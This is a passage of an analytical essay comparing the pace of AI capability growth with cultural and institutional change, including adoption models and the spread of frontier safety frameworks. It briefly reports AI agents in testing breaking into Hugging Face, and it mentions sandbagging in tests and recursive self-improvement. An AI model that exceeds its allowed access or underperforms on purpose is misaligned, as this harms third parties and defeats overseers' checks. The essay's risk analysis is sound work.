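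METR addressed some of these problems in November with a new set of evaluations that includes longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse where success depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

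Progress looks steadier on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates by combining results from many benchmarks into one scale. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score grew about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. In September 2026, Epoch put the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year. On this measure, progress in released models sped up once and then stayed about the same.

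The rate may be different for unreleased models. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its findings on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

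There are good reasons to be cautious about this result. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look more impressive than it is. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement. The acceleration is clearest when the data include three models that Anthropic had not released. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue for one jump and no lasting change of pace.

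### Work inside the companies

OpenAI has published figures for tasks that are closer to ordinary work than METR's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that its coding agents' success rate on research tasks rose between March and October 2026 from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to serve models.

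In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data of this kind to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. He seems right that the gap is large. In October OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, months after METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. He also argues that the gap is widening, because from June to October the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly than forecasts based on METR's trend predicted.

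Growth looks faster at lower reliability. By October the agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had on two-to-four-hour tasks in March. So at a success rate of around a quarter, the length of task they could handle more than doubled in seven months. Slow growth at 80 per cent reliability matters to a company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised, but it is less reassuring about hazards that need only an occasional success.

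Even a large gain for individuals can become a smaller one for an organisation, because a researcher who writes code much faster may still have to wait for an experiment to finish. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, while METR estimated that the company's progress had roughly doubled. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because people answered them with little effort. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a small METR pilot, measured people directly and found a modest gain. People using a newer Claude model took about 4.4 hours to match what users of Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

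### Deployment and its effects

Outside these companies, adoption is slower. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to US Census Bureau figures discussed in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) and *AI and Employment* (Alex Tabarrok, 2026). In the logistic model, that is an advantage of about 0.38 per year, which would take a practice from 5 to 95 per cent of firms in about 16 years. This estimate relies on only two data points, and a yes-or-no figure doesn't measure how much a firm uses AI. But even a fairly large error wouldn't remove the contrast with a doubling time of four months.

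Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, argue that powerful technologies typically spread slowly and that AI will take decades to spread through the economy. In their account, new methods first have to be turned into products and adopted, and organisations then take much longer to rearrange their work around them. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly forty years, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and production lines. Where mistakes can do serious harm, as in medicine or driving, developers also have to move slowly enough to gather experience safely. On this view, institutions will have time to adapt because they themselves determine how fast AI spreads.

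AI-led AI research is one reason to doubt this. AI companies can use their own products without waiting for anyone else to adopt them. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October, 62 per cent more than in September. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement) that if better models speed up research, the next model arrives sooner and speeds it up further, and each round leaves less time to check a model before it helps to build its successor. Narayanan and Kapoor anticipated this point and replied that the effects on society would remain slow even if research on AI methods became arbitrarily fast, because new methods would still have to pass through products and organisations.

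That answer works only for effects that depend on organisations adopting something. A stolen model or an engineered virus can do harm even if no organisation adopts it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The break-in did not depend on other firms using those agents. For such harms, one capable system in one place may be enough, and the relevant rate is how fast capabilities improve.

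Gradual disempowerment, by contrast, requires firms and governments to hand over many decisions to AI, so it can't get far ahead of deployment, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument largely applies to it. A person can therefore believe that culture has decades to respond to gradual disempowerment but only months to respond to another danger.

### When might the dangerous capabilities arrive?

Current forecasts differ by more than twenty years. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation of METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their successors without human help, less than a year away. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In July 2026, forecasters on the website Metaculus put the first general AI system in October 2032. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reported a median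 of 2050 among experts and 2047 among people with strong forecasting records, assuming such a system arrives this century.

The forecasts differ partly because they concern different events. The Institute's forecasters considered AI that outperforms nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is much harder to achieve than automating research inside one company. A dangerous capability could appear well before either.

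The Institute and Metaculus forecasts also predate METR's November findings, which surprised some well-informed people. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but said it had no confidence in this conclusion and that its view of possible obstacles had changed several times during the investigation.

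### Doublings, hazards and response lags

The fastest practice in the earlier table of adoption times, with an advantage of 2 per year, takes 2.9 years to go from 5 to 95 per cent. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it would double about nine times in that period and grow about 400-fold, from 12-hour tasks to tasks of two and a half working years. If it doubles every seven months, it would double about five times and grow about 30-fold, from 12-hour tasks to tasks of about nine working weeks.

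This is the most vivid way to put the objection, but it proves less than it seems to, because the trend would soon pass the longest task anyone could time. A human career is about 80,000 hours, which is fewer than thirteen doublings from 12 hours. At four months per doubling, the trend would pass that length in just over four years, so it is meaningless to count doublings over the decades that some norms need to spread.

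A longer time horizon does not necessarily make a model more dangerous. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By the same reasoning, a model could attempt a thousand one-hour break-ins without any increase in its horizon. A model that could spend a year improving accounting software, however, might add little danger. The danger depends on which tasks a model can do, who can use it, what it tends to do unasked, and how good the defences are.

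The 50 per cent figure can also mislead because it doesn't show how much repeated attempts would help. An attacker who can easily try again doesn't need a reliable tool, and if each attempt were a coin toss, ten attempts would almost guarantee a success. But METR found that on tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repetition would help only with the tasks where results were mixed.

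A better comparison is between the arrival of a particular hazard and the response lag, the time from the first sign of that hazard to a working safeguard. A society is protected if

response lag ≤ date of possible harm − date of first sign

AI's rate of progress matters because it affects the right-hand side. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the first sign appears when models can do one-hour tasks in some dangerous field, and serious harm becomes possible at 32 hours. That leaves five doublings of warning, or 35 months if each takes seven months, 20 months if each takes four, and under 15 months if each takes 89 days. A response that takes two years would be in time at the slowest rate and late at the other two. If progress then became twice as fast, as METR thinks it has at Anthropic, the remaining warning would halve.

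How much warning people get also depends on who sees the first sign. Anthropic finished training its three unreleased models between July and October, but the public didn't learn until November how much they had changed the trend. Even for public models, METR needs at least one or two weeks for an evaluation, and it hasn't published horizons for several recent ones. Faster measurement or earlier disclosure would therefore give people more time to respond without slowing AI or speeding up anything else in the culture. How long real responses take has to be studied directly, because it can't be worked out from a doubling time.

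### Does AI speed culture up too?

AI may also change the pace of cultural evolution, because people increasingly use it to write, search and make decisions. The comparison so far has treated that pace as fixed.

Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to speed up cultural change, and they think this is dangerous. AI systems can generate and test far more cultural variants than people can, much as online platforms already test which headlines attract the most clicks. This could produce more persuasive conspiracy theories and more addictive entertainment, and displace customs that took centuries to develop and help keep the peace. Societies have usually developed what Kulveit and colleagues call cultural "antibodies" through experience; for example, people slowly learned to distrust spam emails. If harmful variants appear faster than people learn to recognise them, culture could change faster while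 its capacity to correct mistakes falls further behind.

Their argument identifies a real possibility but gives no rates, and correction might speed up too. One of their own examples supports both possibilities. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted an erratic and hostile character that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the texts entered the training data of later models, some of which can now imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. A cultural variant had spread by a new route, but AI companies now usually adjust their models to prevent this imitation, so a few engineers could provide a defence without waiting for the public to develop one. They could do this because the problem was visible and the companies had an interest in fixing it.

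Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, is less confident that problems can be corrected afterwards, because people in a culture that AI has changed may no longer see anything to correct. He proposes citizens' assemblies to set rules for AI's cultural uses, but admits that their 18-month cycles couldn't keep up with deployment, so he wants new kinds of application to need permission before release. At four months per doubling, the time horizon would grow more than twentyfold between one assembly and the next.

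AI may also make past rates of cultural change a worse guide to the future. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* argues that AI models are getting better at measuring a culture's present state but worse at forecasting its direction, because they are now part of the culture and are changing it.

Another argument is that AI could slow culture down. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) adapts Henrich's 2004 model of how skills accumulate over generations. Each simulated person tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most fall short, but a few happen to surpass their teacher, and the next generation copies them. The typical copying error, α, and the spread of outcomes, β, determine the result. If the most skilled person has skill *z*, learners draw their skill from a bell-like curve with a long upper tail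 (a Gumbel distribution) that peaks at *z* − α.

From the properties of that distribution, the best of *N* learners improves on the previous best by an average of

β(ln *N* + 0.577) − α

Smaller errors help, but so does a wide spread of outcomes, because progress depends on the rare person who does much better than the rest.

Zhong and colleagues assume that AI reduces both the errors and the spread. People who use it as a complement, asking for suggestions but doing the work themselves, have 20 per cent smaller errors and 5 per cent less spread. People who use it as a substitute, letting it do most of the work, halve both. The table applies these percentages to a population of 1,000, with invented starting values of α = 4 and β = 1.

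| Everyone uses AI as | Average learner, compared with the previous best | Best learner, compared with the previous best |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | −3.4 | +3.5 |
| A complement | −2.7 | +3.9 |
| A substitute | −1.7 | +1.7 |

The average learner does best using AI as a substitute, but the best learner then improves only half as much per generation as without AI. In simulations by Zhong and colleagues, where a tenth of the population uses AI at the start, those who use it as a substitute lead at first, but the population that uses it as a complement overtakes them after 18 generations.

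People in the model also copy the AI habits of others who seem more skilled. Within any one generation, substitute users are more skilled on average, so their habit takes over a well-mixed population, even though everyone would eventually be better off with complements.

These generations are rounds of learning and have no specified length. If AI made each round less than half as long, the population of substitute users in the table would still advance faster per year than people without AI. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't model this possibility, and that their model, like Henrich's, has little direct empirical support. Some experiments do suggest that people who write with AI produce more similar work. The model therefore provides a reason AI might slow cumulative improvement, but doesn't establish whether it will.

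When Zhong and colleagues divided the population into three groups and had people learn mostly from their own group, the complement habit could win, because the groups that adopted it eventually did better and the others copied them. Across repeated runs, this happened only when more than about 90 per cent of learning stayed within the group. When people learned more from other groups, the substitute habit spread everywhere before the long-term advantage of complements could show. More contact between groups helped standard weights to spread, but the benefit of those weights was visible much sooner. If a practice's benefits appear only after many rounds, as with many safety precautions, it first needs protection from rivals that look better in the meantime.

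## Can people steer cultural evolution on purpose?

A government or an industry body could provide that protection, for example by subsidising the practice or banning competing ones. This would be intentional cultural evolution, which means deliberately steering which variants arise, spread and persist. It is a direct reply to the timescale-mismatch objection, because a good practice would need fewer rounds of copying and failure to spread.

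### Breeders and policy-makers

Richerson and colleagues trace their distinction between agentic and blind forces to Darwin. Victorian breeders transformed many plants and animals by choosing which ones reproduced, and Darwin argued that natural selection could produce adaptations without anyone choosing. Culture changes in both ways. When Polynesian explorers set out to find uninhabited islands, crews with better boats or better navigation were probably more likely to survive and pass on what they knew. This natural selection would have worked even if nobody could tell which boats were better. But a boatbuilder can also compare two hulls in the harbour and copy the faster one, and a chief can forbid crews to sail in the slower one. The boatbuilder may find the better design in an afternoon, while natural selection requires long voyages on which some crews die.

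A boatbuilder who changes her design on purpose improves it faster only if she judges well. Richerson and colleagues point out that culture can tolerate a higher rate of change than genes can, to the extent that the changes are better than random. If people guess badly, changing things more often produces more mistakes.

Richerson and colleagues describe policy-making as a form of artificial selection, because people use collective choice to change behaviour and institutions before natural selection does. Political leaders often choose to go to war, for example, but natural selection plays a large part in which society's institutions survive it. After the world wars, governments set up the League of Nations and the United Nations to prevent such wars. Richerson and colleagues consider these efforts partly successful, and similar efforts against climate change inadequate so far.

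Steering cultural evolution is harder than the comparison with breeding suggests. A breeder owns her animals, knows what she wants from them and sees the result in the next litter. People who want to change a society have to agree on a goal, gain enough power to pursue it and find out whether their policy worked. Each of these takes time, so deliberate choice works quickly only when people already have a shared goal, the power to pursue it and a way to check the results.

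### Institutional change as a weighted vote

Researchers in cultural evolution have studied individual choice more than collective choice, so Richerson and colleagues draw on political science and economic history for a simple model of how institutions change. Somebody proposes a new rule and recruits supporters, while others defend the existing one. The defenders start with an advantage, because people know the existing rule's benefits and drawbacks better and have built their skills and equipment around it. A majority vote weighted by each participant's power decides the outcome, so in a tyranny one person may decide alone.

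Richerson and colleagues describe the model in words, but it is easy to put into symbols. If bloc *i* holds a share *w*ᵢ of the power, and *s*ᵢ is 1 when the bloc supports the new rule and 0 when it doesn't, the rule changes when

Σ *w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ > 1/2

Suppose four blocs hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of the power, and only the two smallest support a new rule. Together they have 30 per cent, so the old rule stays. If the 30 per cent bloc joins them, support doubles to 60 per cent and the rule changes at once.

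Opinion may have been moving for years before that. Suppose that each bloc backs whatever most of its members want, and that support within the 30 per cent bloc starts at 40 per cent and rises by two percentage points a year. For five years the rule doesn't change. Soon afterwards, supporters become a majority within the bloc, the bloc changes sides and the rule changes abruptly, even though opinion is still moving at the same steady pace.

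Richerson and colleagues say that gay marriage, for example, became possible rather suddenly once most voters and the elite had come to favour it. On climate change, they cite polls suggesting that most citizens support action, but think the fossil fuel industry and its supporters still have enough power to block anything more than small steps. A campaign can therefore persuade most of the public and still fail because some of its opponents have more influence over the decision than ordinary voters do.

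Waiting can make this worse. If the largest bloc's share of power grew from 40 to 51 per cent during those five years, the other three could no longer outvote it, whatever their members had come to believe. People who expect AI companies to become much richer and more influential have a reason to seek rules early, even if public opinion is shifting in their favour.

Once a rule has changed, however, inertia helps keep the new rule in place, so a brief majority can have a lasting effect. If the 10 per cent bloc regretted its vote and joined the opponents, they would hold exactly half the power, which isn't enough for a repeal.

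The model explains why an institution can change quickly after a long period of apparent stability, but it doesn't predict when. From outside, a reform that is a year away may look just like one that will never happen. Richerson and colleagues say that blocs often switch sides because new technology alters how much a rule helps or harms them. Rapid progress in AI could therefore lead some blocs to support restrictions sooner, though it might equally convince them that restrictions would harm them too much.

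### From a new rule to new behaviour

Changing a rule doesn't guarantee that people will behave differently. Efferson, Vogt and von Flüe, in *Activating cultural evolution for good when people differ from each other*, distinguish two ways an intervention can change behaviour. The direct effect is on people who choose differently because the intervention reached them. The indirect effect is on people who then choose differently because they see what others have done. A city that pays some households to install solar panels has a direct effect on those households, and an indirect effect if their neighbours copy them.

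Richerson and colleagues describe a trade-off between the two effects. Suppose that everyone tends to follow the majority, but some people like the new practice more than others. A planner who approaches the willing people gets the most adoption at first, but the resistant people must then be won over by example. If the planner approaches resistant people instead, fewer accept, but those who do can influence a population that still includes all the willing people.

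For example, suppose a village has 100 people. Fifty are willing and will adopt a practice once 10 per cent of the village has adopted it. The other fifty are resistant and will wait until 60 per cent have. The planner can approach only 25 people, and 80 per cent of willing people accept when approached.

| Whom the planner approaches | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Final adopters |
|---|---|---|---|
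| 25 willing people | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| 25 resistant people, of whom 10 accept | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 25 resistant people, of whom 9 accept | 9 | 0 | 9 |

When the planner approaches willing people, the rest of the willing half follows and adoption stops at 50 per cent. If the planner approaches resistant people instead, ten adopters are enough to bring in all fifty willing people, which takes adoption to 60 per cent and persuades everybody else. But if only nine resistant people accept, nobody copies them. A cautious planner might well prefer a reliable 50 per cent to a gamble that could end at either 9 or 100 per cent, especially without knowing the thresholds in advance.

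The indirect effect also takes longer, because people have to observe and copy each other over several rounds. Steering shortens this process by starting it from a better point, but the copying still takes time. A planner with a close deadline should therefore rely more on direct effects. In an industry with only a dozen companies, one binding rule can cover all of them without copying.

Companies may also copy ways of getting round a rule. *Climate change adaptation and the back of the invisible hand* (Barrett and Armstrong, 2023) mentions carbon offset programmes, which award credits for projects that are supposed to reduce emissions. Some have issued too many credits for projects that don't, partly because of incentives the programmes themselves created. When people adapt to a policy in a way that defeats its purpose, the planner has to notice the problem and revise the rule, perhaps several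 times.

### How long has deliberate change taken?

In *Evolving the future*, Wilson, Hayes and colleagues (2014) set out a programme for using evolutionary theory to steer behaviour and culture. They argue that evolutionary processes, left alone, often produce outcomes people don't want, so people need to become "wise managers" of them. They regard randomised trials as a refined form of variation and selection, in which researchers introduce a practice in some places but not others, compare the results and keep what works. This should give faster and more accurate feedback than culture usually provides.

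They also suggest that interventions lasting a few hours can sometimes relieve problems that have gone unsolved for decades. The economics blogger Jason Collins quotes this claim in *A science of intentional change* (2013), but the programme did not persuade him on a first reading. Even if the claim is right, the intervention itself takes up only a small part of the time that matters. It may take years to find out whether it works, and longer still for others to adopt it.

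One example is the Good Behavior Game, in which teachers divide a class into teams and reward those that keep the rules. Biglan and Embry, who had co-written *Evolving the future*, later joined Johansson in offering the game as a model for spreading helpful practices through society (*The PAX Good Behavior Game*, 2020). Researchers began testing it in first- and second-grade classrooms in Baltimore in the 1985–86 school year. *The Good Behavior Game and the future of prevention and treatment* (Kellam, Mackenzie and colleagues) reports that children who had played the game had lower rates of drug and alcohol disorders and of imprisonment for violent crime at ages 19 to 21.

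Those results took more than a decade, although several later trials with shorter follow-up found similar early benefits. Spreading the game has taken even longer. *Classroom effects of a preventive behavioral management program* notes that the game first appeared in the research literature over fifty years ago. *Using a Multicomponent Implementation Strategy to Increase Adoption and Effectiveness* reports small but significant benefits, and says that difficulties in putting the game into practice still threaten its adoption and continued use in schools.

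A trial of the parenting programme Triple P produced results sooner. Researchers randomly assigned 18 counties in South Carolina to receive the programme or continue with their usual services, and trained more than 600 people who already worked with families. Evidence-Based Programs' *The Triple P System* (2018) reports that two years after assignment, the programme had reduced county-wide rates of child maltreatment, hospital visits for maltreatment injuries and foster-care placements by 13 to 33 per cent. But five years after the results appeared, the criminologist Manuel Eisner gave seven reasons to doubt them in *The South Carolina Triple P System Population Trial to Prevent Child Maltreatment* (2014). A trial of Triple P in Birmingham, England, found no effect.

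Two years is quick for a social programme, but if AI time horizons double every four months, they would double six times while the researchers waited. Feedback can come faster when people don't have to wait for children to grow up, as the Baltimore researchers did. A bank, for example, can find out within a day whether its staff will open a fraudulent email. Steering should therefore work faster against dangers that people can test for directly than against those whose effects take years to appear.

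### Ostrom's principles and a school that closed

Other attempts at steering start from practices that have already lasted. The political economist Elinor Ostrom, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2009, studied how people share fisheries, pastures, forests and irrigation systems without ruining them. She identified eight design principles in the successful cases:

1. The group and the resource have clear boundaries.
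2. The rules suit local conditions, and members' benefits are in proportion to what they contribute.
3. Members can take part in changing the rules.
4. Somebody accountable to the members monitors how people behave.
5. Penalties start small and increase with repeated offences.
6. Members can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. Outside authorities respect the group's right to govern itself.
8. In larger systems, small groups form part of bigger ones that handle wider problems.

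These principles could save a new group much trial and error, because its members can start from what worked elsewhere. The biologist David Sloan Wilson, who led the work on *Evolving the future*, tried this in a school and describes the outcome in Prosocial World's *Why Best Practices Don’t Spread* (2014).

In 2009 the school district in Binghamton, New York, asked David Sloan Wilson to help design the Regents Academy, a programme for students who were failing most of their courses. He and his colleagues used Elinor Ostrom's design principles and two others suited to education. In the first year, the students greatly outperformed a randomly assigned comparison group and did as well in state exams as the city's average high-school student. Good design can therefore work within a year, at least in a small group with plenty of autonomy.

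The academy didn't last. Its principal moved to another post in the second year, and Wilson found that many teachers had followed her instructions without knowing the reasons for them. He and his colleagues put the principles on posters in every room and made each staff member responsible for monitoring one principle. This helped, and he thought the staff could now pass the principles on themselves. But the district's administrators wanted to move more students into the programme and made decisions about it without consulting its leaders. Eventually a new superintendent decided that struggling students shouldn't be separated from the others. Wilson withdrew, and the academy closed the following year.

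Wilson blames the academy's closure mainly on the district's disregard for the seventh principle, self-government. That seems plausible, but one school can't test the principles very well if its success is credited to following them and its failure is blamed on violating them. The case does show that good results may not protect a practice from people with more power, since the academy's supporters had almost no power in the weighted vote.

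Applying Ostrom's principles to global dangers is harder still. Waring and colleagues note that in models where groups evolve sustainable rules, each group controls a local resource. A village that limits its own fishing keeps more fish if it can keep outsiders away. But a country that takes demanding precautions against a global danger bears the whole burden and shares the benefit with countries that did nothing.

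### Who steers, and towards what?

In *A Governance Innovation Crisis* (Overcoming Bias), the economist Robin Hanson contrasts "dumb" cultural evolution with managed cultural evolution. Dumb evolution keeps a culture well adapted only if there are enough different cultures, strong enough selection between them and suitable rates of change. He thinks the modern world falls far short of these conditions. Wilson (2021), in *Managing multilevel cultural evolution in theory and practice*, also says that leaving culture alone is far more likely to produce problems than solutions.

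Managed evolution requires a culture to coordinate on a goal and pursue it by reason. Hanson prefers it, but says no form of government has yet proved competent enough for this, and that finding one "may well take a while". In another Overcoming Bias post, he says people would have to learn how to track and steer culture, build governments that achieve the goals people give them, and change common values so that people care more about adaptation. He suggests that companies could learn to manage their own cultures first, since this might be profitable. For governments, one of his proposals is futarchy, in which betting markets choose the policies that traders expect to do best by an agreed measure.

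People can agree on something much narrower than Hanson's goal of keeping a whole civilisation adaptive over the long term. This matters because the reply from steering would fail if any steering first required new forms of government and new values, which could take decades. The governments that signed the Montreal Protocol had to agree about ozone-damaging chemicals but little else. Waring and colleagues likewise recommend dealing with the most pressing global problem first and then moving on to the next.

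Hanson's goal is also risky to adopt for AI. He remarks that because capitalism already runs most of the AI world, cultural drift might end soon after AIs replace humans wholesale in the economy. A culture could therefore become better adapted in his sense while humans lost their place in it. As Barrett and Armstrong explain, a practice is adaptive in evolutionary theory if its followers survive and reproduce better than they would by doing something else in the same circumstances. Revenge killing can be adaptive where everyone else takes revenge, even if the whole society would like to stop. Evolution doesn't guarantee human wellbeing, so people who want to steer culture have to specify which outcomes they value.

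Waring and colleagues agree that escaping such traps depends on foresight, planning and collective action. Steering is most needed for global rules, which people would have to build despite group-level selection. But reformers also face the strongest opposition to these rules, since the groups that must consent may gain from current arrangements.

Managed competition could partly help. Waring and colleagues point out that markets and research-grant competitions already make rivalry between groups useful, and they suggest designing similar contests to find ways for nations to cooperate. A research funder can select among dozens of proposals every year without any laboratory closing. Such contests could quickly produce better ideas for inspections or treaties, but governments would still have to agree to adopt them.

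Richerson and colleagues advise scientists who want to influence policy to "engage for the long haul", because one-off expert advice hardly ever succeeds. Long engagement may also reveal that a drastic measure is unnecessary. In their view, China didn't need its harsh one-child policy, because birth rates were already falling when it began. When a trend is slow or going the wrong way, people may need to push harder. They consider public and private investment in wind, solar power and batteries a dramatic success that now makes moving the energy system away from fossil fuels seem possible.

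Whether steering works in time depends largely on when it begins, because in the weighted vote most of the delay comes before the rule changes. In the earlier example, a hazard gives five doublings of warning, or 20 months if each doubling takes four months. Reformers who start at the first sign of danger, with 40 per cent support in the decisive bloc and a gain of two points a year, would win more than three years too late. If earlier campaigning had already raised support to 49 per cent, they would win in a little over six months.

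## How quickly do safety practices spread among AI developers?

At most a few dozen companies train highly capable general-purpose AI models, so a campaign to change how they behave has far fewer people to persuade than a campaign to change a country's laws. These companies watch each other closely. Many also publish their safety policies, so we can see when they adopted a practice and look for signs that they copied a competitor.

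### What companies inherit and what they copy

In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter proposed that routines do for companies some of what genes do for animals. A routine is a regular way of doing something, such as the steps a bank follows to approve a loan. New staff learn the routine from their colleagues, so it stays much the same even as people leave. Routines change when managers look for better ones, and they become more common when the companies that use them grow.

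An AI developer might routinely test whether each new model could help someone build a biological weapon. Some of its employees know which tests to run, how to tell whether the model is performing below its real ability, and whom to call about a bad result. A competitor can read a description of the testing in an afternoon without learning how to do it.

In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell gave three reasons why organisations in the same field become so similar. The first is pressure from governments, clients and others that the organisations depend on. The second is imitation, since managers who are unsure what works tend to copy organisations that seem successful. The third is shared professional norms, because people with the same training, or in the same associations, bring the same idea of good practice to different employers.

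Only imitation involves one company copying another. With professional norms, several companies learn from the same teachers. Legal pressure may make companies alike even if none of them knows what the others are doing.

### The spread of safety frameworks

The practice with the longest record is the frontier safety framework, a developer's published policy linking dangerous capability levels to required safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes many examples. Anthropic's framework required stronger safeguards for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's framework had two levels. Models at the "High" level needed safeguards before release, and models at the "Critical" level also needed them during development.

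METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. OpenAI followed in December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

A few days later, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a framework, to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below those thresholds. Four more companies joined later. According to MLex (2025), signatories were due to present their frameworks before the next summit, which began in Paris on 10 February 2025.

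The table below counts frameworks among all twenty eventual signatories. It combines the companies' own publication dates with successive editions of METR's comparison and of its list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

| Period | New frameworks | Total | Share of the 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | 1 | 5% |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | 2 | 10% |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | 3 | 15% |
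| June to December 2024 | Naver, Magic | 5 | 25% |
| January to mid-March 2025 | Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI (draft) | 11 | 55% |
| Late March 2025 | Nvidia | 12 | 60% |
| April to December 2025 | None | 12 | 60% |

Frameworks therefore took about a year and a half to spread from one company to more than half of the signatories. In the logistic model, going from 5 to 60 per cent in that time corresponds to an advantage of about 2.2 per year, slightly more than the fastest example in the earlier table of adoption times. If adoption had continued along this curve, 17 or 18 companies would have had a framework by December 2025, but the number was still twelve.

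While safety frameworks spread to twelve companies, the best AI models went from GPT-4 to models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose time horizon was about 17 times as long.

Thirteen of the 16 original signatories had no framework when they made their promise in Seoul, and seven of those published one within about ten months. In December 2025, METR still listed no framework from Inflection AI, Mistral, Zhipu or Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, or from two later signatories, 01.AI and MiniMax. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices such as phones. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that none of the three Chinese signatories had kept the promise.

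Counting only signatories makes adoption look more complete than it was, because they had all promised to adopt frameworks. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's leading developers, never signed. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assessed nine companies and advised four of them to publish a full framework: Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). But the three highest-ranked companies in the index, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all had frameworks within eight months of the first.

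If only the most capable models pose a danger, it may be enough for the leading companies to adopt a safeguard. Holdouts matter more if many developers could cause the harm, and several holdouts release models that anyone can download. Some holdouts may have unpublished frameworks, since companies that sign the European Union's code of practice on AI have to give one to the EU's AI Office.

### The label and the substance

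The twelve frameworks differ considerably in what they cover. According to METR, all twelve describe safeguards for deployment, some kind of accountability and a procedure for updating the policy. Eleven deal with protecting a model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. But only nine set capability thresholds, eight specify when the company would halt development, and seven commit to tests designed to draw out a model's full abilities.

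The frameworks of Naver, Cohere and Nvidia have no capability thresholds. Cohere's covers malware and discriminatory outputs but not biological weapons, which most of the others include. If a strict definition is used and these three companies are excluded, nine of the twenty signatories, or 45 per cent, had adopted the practice by the end of 2025.

John Meyer and Brian Rowan, also sociologists, offered an explanation for this kind of gap in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argued that organisations often adopt formal structures because outsiders expect them, and keep those structures apart from daily work. A university might set up an ethics committee that satisfies its funders but has no say over which projects go ahead. If AI companies behave like this, the name of a safety practice should spread faster than the practice itself.

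*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent (Cohere) to 34 per cent (Anthropic), with a median of 18 per cent. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause development, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has kept its word. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors.

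These scores don't measure what the companies do. A company can do less than it promises, as Meyer and Rowan would expect, or take precautions that it hasn't written down. It may also have a legal reason to write less, because California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, allows fines when a company violates its own framework, which makes specific promises riskier than vague ones. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field, and that some discretion may be sensible while the science is still uncertain.

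A company that copied the best of its competitors on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. The gap is widest for governance (who makes decisions about risk and who checks them), where the best commitments add up to 75 per cent and the median company scores 20 per cent. For example, only Anthropic described in any detail an executive position responsible for risk.

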